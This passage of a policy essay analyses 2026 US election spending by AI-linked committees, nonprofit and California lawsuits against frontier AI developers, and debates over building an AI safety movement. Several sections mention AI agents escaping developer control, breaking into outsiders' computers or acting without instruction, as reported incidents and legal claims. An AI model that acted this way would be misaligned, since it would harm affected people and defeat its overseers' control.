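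In the general election, the industry spent the most on backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost. Accounts of the spending range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. The higher figure, from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, combines spending by American Mission and a second committee, Building the Future.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found on the morning after the election that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, after spending $74.7 million on the losing side. The defeat was much bigger for crypto than for the AI industry, because over $64 million of that total was crypto money spent on a single race, the Ohio Senate contest. The AI money in the losing races on White's list comes to about $7 million, nearly $1 million of which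 came from Public First in an Alabama primary.

Pro-regulation groups did win some seats that should be useful to them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the US House, as will Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Rutinel defeated a sitting Republican in a competitive district. Wiener represents a heavily Democratic city, so his win mostly shows that voters there did not object to him.

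### Did AI move votes?

Politicians and campaigners quickly said that it did. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Casar called the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake, and that Bores called alliances with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Public First's Brad Carson claimed "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. All three want other politicians to believe it. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

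The best direct evidence comes from exit polls. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because voters can call a dozen factors major when a pollster reads out a list. They may also say that an issue mattered when they had already chosen a party for other reasons. Before the election, HR NEWS found that voters were wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. The exit poll question also combines AI with data centres, and someone who voted against a data centre because of an electricity bill was not necessarily expressing a view on loss of control over AI.

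Democrats also won in places where AI played little visible part, and the national swing was large enough to explain most of the results. Republicans lost Senate seats in Texas and Kansas as well, which makes Graham's defeat in a state Trump had carried by 18 points less surprising. Several winning Democrats campaigned on data centres, but they may have chosen the subject because they already knew it was popular in their districts.

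Researchers could test the claim by comparing the swing in districts with planned data centres with that in similar districts without them, or by interviewing the same voters before and after they saw advertisements about AI. Until someone does, it is reasonable to say that opposing the AI industry did not hurt Democrats and may have helped some. There is no good evidence that fear of catastrophic AI decided any race.

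Campaigners can still benefit if members of Congress mistakenly think that colleagues lost their seats because of AI, since those members will be more careful about opposing a popular AI bill. The industry may soon be able to correct that belief, because Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028.

The new majority can choose which bills committees consider, and it can demand documents and testimony. Senator Ed Markey has promised to send technology executives many subpoenas. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a federal law would need either his agreement or many Republican votes. He has expressed some openness to further guardrails, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The proposal is probably the weakest of Kingdon's three requirements. Legislators have heard calls for audits,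 licences, a moratorium and a ban, and the groups behind these calls have not agreed on one for the new Congress.

### The lawsuit of 12 November

Nine days after the election, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

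The four groups form a small coalition with rather different concerns. In their press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Heat Initiative emphasises children harmed by chatbots, and Irreplaceable mentions work, schools and household bills. The Alliance for Secure AI is more concerned with catastrophic risk. They agree on one demand, a freeze, which they could make without negotiating the contents of a regulatory system.

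They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It lets plaintiffs use violations of other laws as the basis for a claim, so they do not need a statute written for frontier AI. According to Bot Mutiny, they object to five practices:

- recursive self-improvement
- work on superintelligence or artificial general intelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
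- putting models into use that break into outsiders' computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain.

The plaintiffs argue that these practices create a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a whole community's health, safety or property. They add that the companies are violating state policies on the safe development of frontier AI and on unauthorised access to computers (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not, for example, escape responsibility for an attack merely by saying that nobody told the agents to carry it out.

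Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property. The four groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. A 2023 ruling strengthens their argument, because the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as enough in a case that doctors had brought against the insurer Aetna. The defendants will probably reply that some of these groups exist to campaign against AI.

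Much of the evidence consists of executives' own warnings. The complaint quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning in an investor filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Quoting the companies is clever because they cannot easily dismiss their own statements as alarmism. But a judge will still want to know whether a particular practice is unlawful now, and a forecast about future systems does not prove that it is.

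The plaintiffs want two orders. The first would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had when the groups filed the suit. The second would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. The first order has the same problem as the 2023 pause letter, because a judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at biology and worse at coding is "more capable". It would also keep the company with the best model permanently ahead of the other four, while developers outside the case could overtake them all.

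No ruling had appeared by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response. The case is at its very beginning.

### What a court can do that a legislature has not

A court has to deal with a properly filed case, even if only to dismiss it, while a legislature can ignore a bill for years. Plaintiffs don't need a sponsor, a committee vote or a governor's signature. If their case survives early attempts to dismiss it, they can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. A judge can also order a company to stop before a catastrophe happens, and penalise it for contempt if it disobeys. Neither Congress nor the Accord currently does this.

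Earlier plaintiffs made similar requests. A proposed class action in 2023 sought a temporary freeze on OpenAI's commercial products and their development, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2025 a resident of Hawaii asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI demonstrated adequate safety measures. He recounts in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president.

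The companies are likely to make a version of that argument again. California courts can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated economic policy, and freezing an industry's research comes close to that. The companies may also argue that California has already chosen its rules in SB 53. In 1999 the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted. But it added that failing to prohibit something is not the same as permitting it. This helps the plaintiffs, because SB 53 does not expressly authorise anyone to build systems that escape control.

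California's own suit, filed on 16 November, is narrower and looks easier to win. It uses the same statute and public nuisance theory, but only against OpenAI, and it concentrates on past events. The attorney general does not have to show that he lost money. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is not asking for an industry-wide freeze.

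The fines alone would not deter OpenAI, and an order to change how it tests its models would matter far more. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and OpenAI has reported losing control of agents more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. The court could count many more violations if it found that OpenAI had misled individual customers.

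An injunction is a poor substitute for a statute. It binds only the companies in the case, a higher court can suspend it during an appeal, and a judge has no staff of engineers to check compliance. But an injunction could make a statute more likely. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to Florida's case by asking for policies that cover the entire industry and "not just one company". A developer facing different orders from judges in several states has a reason to want a single federal law, though it may ask for one that also stops the lawsuits.

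## Whether a broad movement would help or harm AI safety policy

Some people who want strict rules on frontier AI would rather not have a popular movement behind them. They expect it to pick up other causes, divide the political parties and embarrass the experts who advise officials. Others think that if experts win rules without public backing, the next government can drop them. The evidence so far suggests that broad support helps most when the demand is already settled, and that extinction is a poor subject for recruiting the general public.

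### The case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) against attempts by funders and safety groups to build a popular constituency for AI safety.

Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which safety policies will prove useful, so campaigners must be able to change their minds. People who join a movement for a particular demand may regard any change as betrayal, even when the demand is outdated, such as a call to pause AI development at the level of GPT-4. He notes that the Leave campaign in Britain's EU referendum united people with very different motives, but nobody could easily rally those people behind another issue.

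Campaigners could respond by choosing a demand less likely to become outdated, such as independent certification. Leicht doubts that modest measures like transparency rules can attract mass support. But the Big Ask campaign mobilised voters across Britain for a fairly dry climate bill.

Leicht also points out that AI safety campaigners have no good measure of success. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose, but nobody can observe a drop in the risk of extinction. Incident reports under the new state laws may help a little, though a fall in reports could just mean that companies are reporting fewer of their incidents.

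Leicht's other main worry is that donors could discredit existing support. He thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because politicians believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety funders had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. Some campaigners reply that votes count no matter who inspired them. Leicht answers that a politician cares about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, and that activists recruited by a donor are a less reliable sign.

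Some current campaigns are open to this criticism. ControlAI pays online creators to make videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million. Campaigns ordinarily pay for attention, but views gained this way are weak evidence of how many people were already worried.

Leicht would prefer a mix of narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, the youth organisation that sponsored SB 53. A broad coalition could consist of such groups, so his argument is weaker against an alliance of existing unions and churches than against a new mass organisation for AI safety or an alliance that a safety funder assembles and pays for.

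### The case for a movement

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, takes the opposite view. In *AI is on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe most advocacy on AI as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". They think movements may be well suited to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, because movements can press companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants.

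Experts have won rules that didn't last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump rescinded. It also mentions the weakening of the EU AI Act, but that example is less convincing because a broad alliance of organisations supported the Act.

Cathy Rogers told Transformer that the climate movement benefits from using many tactics. Some groups try to change how people think, while others buy shares in energy companies or work to elect green candidates. They can disagree about tactics because they share the aim of slowing and reversing warming. Rogers was unsure whether groups concerned with AI could find a similar shared aim, but suggested they might if they met regularly.

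Both sides can cite the protests against genetically modified crops. According to *Go Mobilize*, the protesters won a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s, against powerful companies and without a clear disaster to serve as a warning. Anyone who thinks the crops were safe could say the movement won a bad policy. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of the British abolitionists, who combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. They took twenty years to end the slave trade, and people who expect superintelligence soon may consider that too slow.

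### Data centres and drift

Leicht expects a broad movement to drift towards causes that are easier to win support for. Data centres are a good test of this, because far more people campaign against them than for AI safety. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a technology founder counts more than 800 community groups opposing data centres in 49 US states. The founder says opponents blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of 2026.

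Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, told Transformer that people with a poor understanding of the issues would overwhelm a wider alliance. He gave the example of water use, a common point of dispute. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. The country takes roughly 320 billion gallons from rivers, lakes and aquifers every day, so the national share is tiny, though a large site can still strain the supply of a dry county. Rogers thinks experts underestimate how well the public can follow complicated subjects.

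The bigger problem is that a company can satisfy these protesters without making AI any safer. It can recycle its cooling water, pay for new power lines or move to another county, and then train the same model. A safety group that had relied on the protesters would then lose their support.

Drift towards other issues has been limited so far. At the joint march in London in February 2026, protesters often mentioned data centres and water, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. One supporting group, Global Action Plan, coordinated demonstrations against data centres the same weekend. The organisers' joint demands still focused on AI itself. The moratorium call of September 2026 drifted slightly further, because its supporters made environmental due diligence a condition for resuming development, which could delay a model even if it passed every safety test.

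*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and town halls and treating people there as equals. This is sensible advice for recruiting, but a coalition must also decide who can change its demand. It could, for example, let members campaign on water use under their own names but require every member's consent before adding it to the joint demand.

### Does growth divide the parties?

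Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that environmental causes can run into divisive political subjects as they grow. He wants to avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs".

In *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024), Jeffrey Heninger found that environmental policy divides Americans by party more than most issues do, and more than it divides people in other countries. It did not always do so. Richard Nixon, a Republican, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, signed a major extension of the Clean Air Act in 1990. Heninger does not think the split was inevitable. In his account, environmental groups drew closer to the Democrats, while industry and conservative think tanks encouraged Republicans to oppose climate policy.

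The timing suggests that the environmental movement's growth alone did not cause the partisan divide. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and members of both parties voted for major environmental laws over the following decade. The gap between the parties became wide only about twenty years later. Britain's Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously after a large public campaign, although the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal it.

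American voters do not yet seem strongly divided over AI along political lines. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, reports a survey in which political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did fell from 41 to 35 percent in a year. The national share fell from 31 to 27 percent, so the gap narrowed.

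National politicians are further apart. Trump prefers a voluntary accord, and two progressives announced the AI bill that followed the Hugging Face attack. If Heninger is right, campaigners should worry less about how many people march than about which politicians speak for them. An AI coalition would be safer recruiting a Republican champion from the start than looking for one after Democrats had written the bill.

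### AI ethics and AI safety

Campaigners against present harms, such as biased software, often call their field AI ethics, while AI safety more often refers to catastrophic risk. The two camps have argued for years. After the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru and three other researchers objected that its supporters focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already causing. Safety campaigners can reply that a rule against biased hiring software would not contain an AI system that nobody can control.

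Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the present harms of AI. In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. Groups campaigning on extinction and groups campaigning on present harms may still compete for money and legislators' time, which the experiments did not measure.

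PauseAI organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a group founded by Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, spoke mainly about corporate power. Illustrators told Transformer that AI was copying and replacing their work. The day ended with small discussion groups, where the organisers welcomed respectful disagreement.

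The camps can therefore share a platform for a day, but they would find it harder to write a bill together. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list measures that could serve both camps, including testing before release, independent audits and liability. They admit that a campaign on present harms could instead produce only a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots. Even an audit law might help only one camp. An auditor who can tell whether a chatbot harms teenagers may not know whether it could help someone make a virus, so the law would have to require both checks.

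### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, think extinction is the wrong subject for a popular campaign. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations for AI.

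Their survey evidence is more direct. In June 2025 the foundation questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The samples were meant to be representative. Sixty percent of respondents worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. AI itself ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as an important problem.

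In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, and the theme ranked in the bottom two for most groups.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so a message that came last could still have persuaded some people. The result does not show that talk of extinction repels anyone. Three messages are also too few to show how well a theme can work. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Campaigners might therefore discuss catastrophe more effectively by describing an engineered virus than by describing the end of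 humanity.

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to its founder's essay, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores compare the subjects with each other and are not percentages of people. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may help explain why a local data centre draws more protesters than a possible catastrophe. The issues that frighten people may differ from those that move them to act. In research by the same group, seen by Transformer, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat.

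The essay also says the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, a claim campaigners should not repeat. The foundation's survey took place in a single month, so the earlier figure would have to come from another poll. The essay does not identify that poll or give the wording of either question. The foundation's press release, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), reports no such fall. Its only figure of 67 percent is for parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite the same survey, write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60 percent. The essay's two figures cannot be assumed to be comparable, so they are not good evidence that concern has halved.

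ControlAI's briefings suggest that politicians may respond differently from the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues partly agree with Leicht, since they too advise against a popular movement devoted narrowly to AI safety. They would build a movement around concerns about jobs and children, then press for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

### When radicals help moderates

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart, but he doubts that the public could do so if the same funders supported both.

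Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, published in 2022. They described moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements to participants. When the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, participants supported the moderate group more because it seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not increase that support. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that staged them.

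Markus Ostarek, Rogers and two colleagues looked for the effect in a real protest. They surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The increase was small, and without a comparison group the researchers could not rule out other causes.

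Rogers also cites Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked its tactics, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with greatly raising the issue's profile, and more moderate groups then made progress. Violent protest is riskier. Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the 1960s found that nonviolent ones helped the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans.

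These results may not apply well to AI. Most British respondents to the Just Stop Oil survey may already have known of Friends of the Earth, because it had campaigned for decades. Few people know any AI safety group, and someone who hears about both PauseAI and Stop AI on the news could easily confuse them.

### Stop AI and the OpenAI lockdown

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after authorities and company security raised the alarm about a threat an activist had allegedly made. Days later, Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI said it had expelled the member and told the police about its concerns, but knew of no specific threat. These early accounts did not establish that the activist had made a threat or planned an attack.

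Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI had no known part in the incident but still had to respond to it, as one would expect from Leicht's argument about association. Without surveys from before and after the lockdown, we cannot tell whether the incident reduced public support for either group.

Campaigners will probably be divided more often by nonviolent lawbreaking, which PauseAI rules out and Stop AI does not. Some activists have looked for legal ways to be harder to ignore. Michael Trazzi, for instance, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices after a brief PauseAI protest frustrated him. A coalition that includes churches and unions should agree in advance whether its members may break the law in its name.

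### What events since September 2026 have tested

In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), Social Change Lab listed five things a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunity. It thought AI had not yet had its trigger event, and that such events mostly amplify existing movements. The Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation were plausible triggers. The most visible responses to them came from politicians, state attorneys general and existing organisations, which fits Social Change Lab's view of trigger events.

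| Claim | Events since September 2026 | How well they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad alliances drift | Four groups with different concerns sued for a freeze on more capable models; supporters of the moratorium call added environmental conditions | Partly: both kept limits on frontier AI, but neither is a mass movement |
| Growth divides the parties | Democrats campaigned against the AI industry and regained Congress | Hardly: Republicans have not yet had to vote on a major AI safety bill in the new Congress |
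| Ethics and safety groups can work together | A child safety group and a catastrophic risk group joined the same lawsuit | Partly: they agreed on a freeze, but not on permanent rules |
| Extinction does not mobilise the public | More than 70 British parliamentarians backed a ban on superintelligence after Coxon's warning | Not tested: these were politicians, many of whom ControlAI may already have briefed |
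| Donors discredit genuine support | AI companies and their critics both spent heavily on the midterms | Not tested: nobody has measured whether legislators discount support that donors have organised |
| Radicals harm moderates | No comparable survey | Not tested |

The lawsuit could become a harder test of drift if the companies offered to settle by giving children strong protection from chatbots while continuing to build more capable models. Heat Initiative would have good reason to accept that offer, and the Alliance for Secure AI to refuse it.
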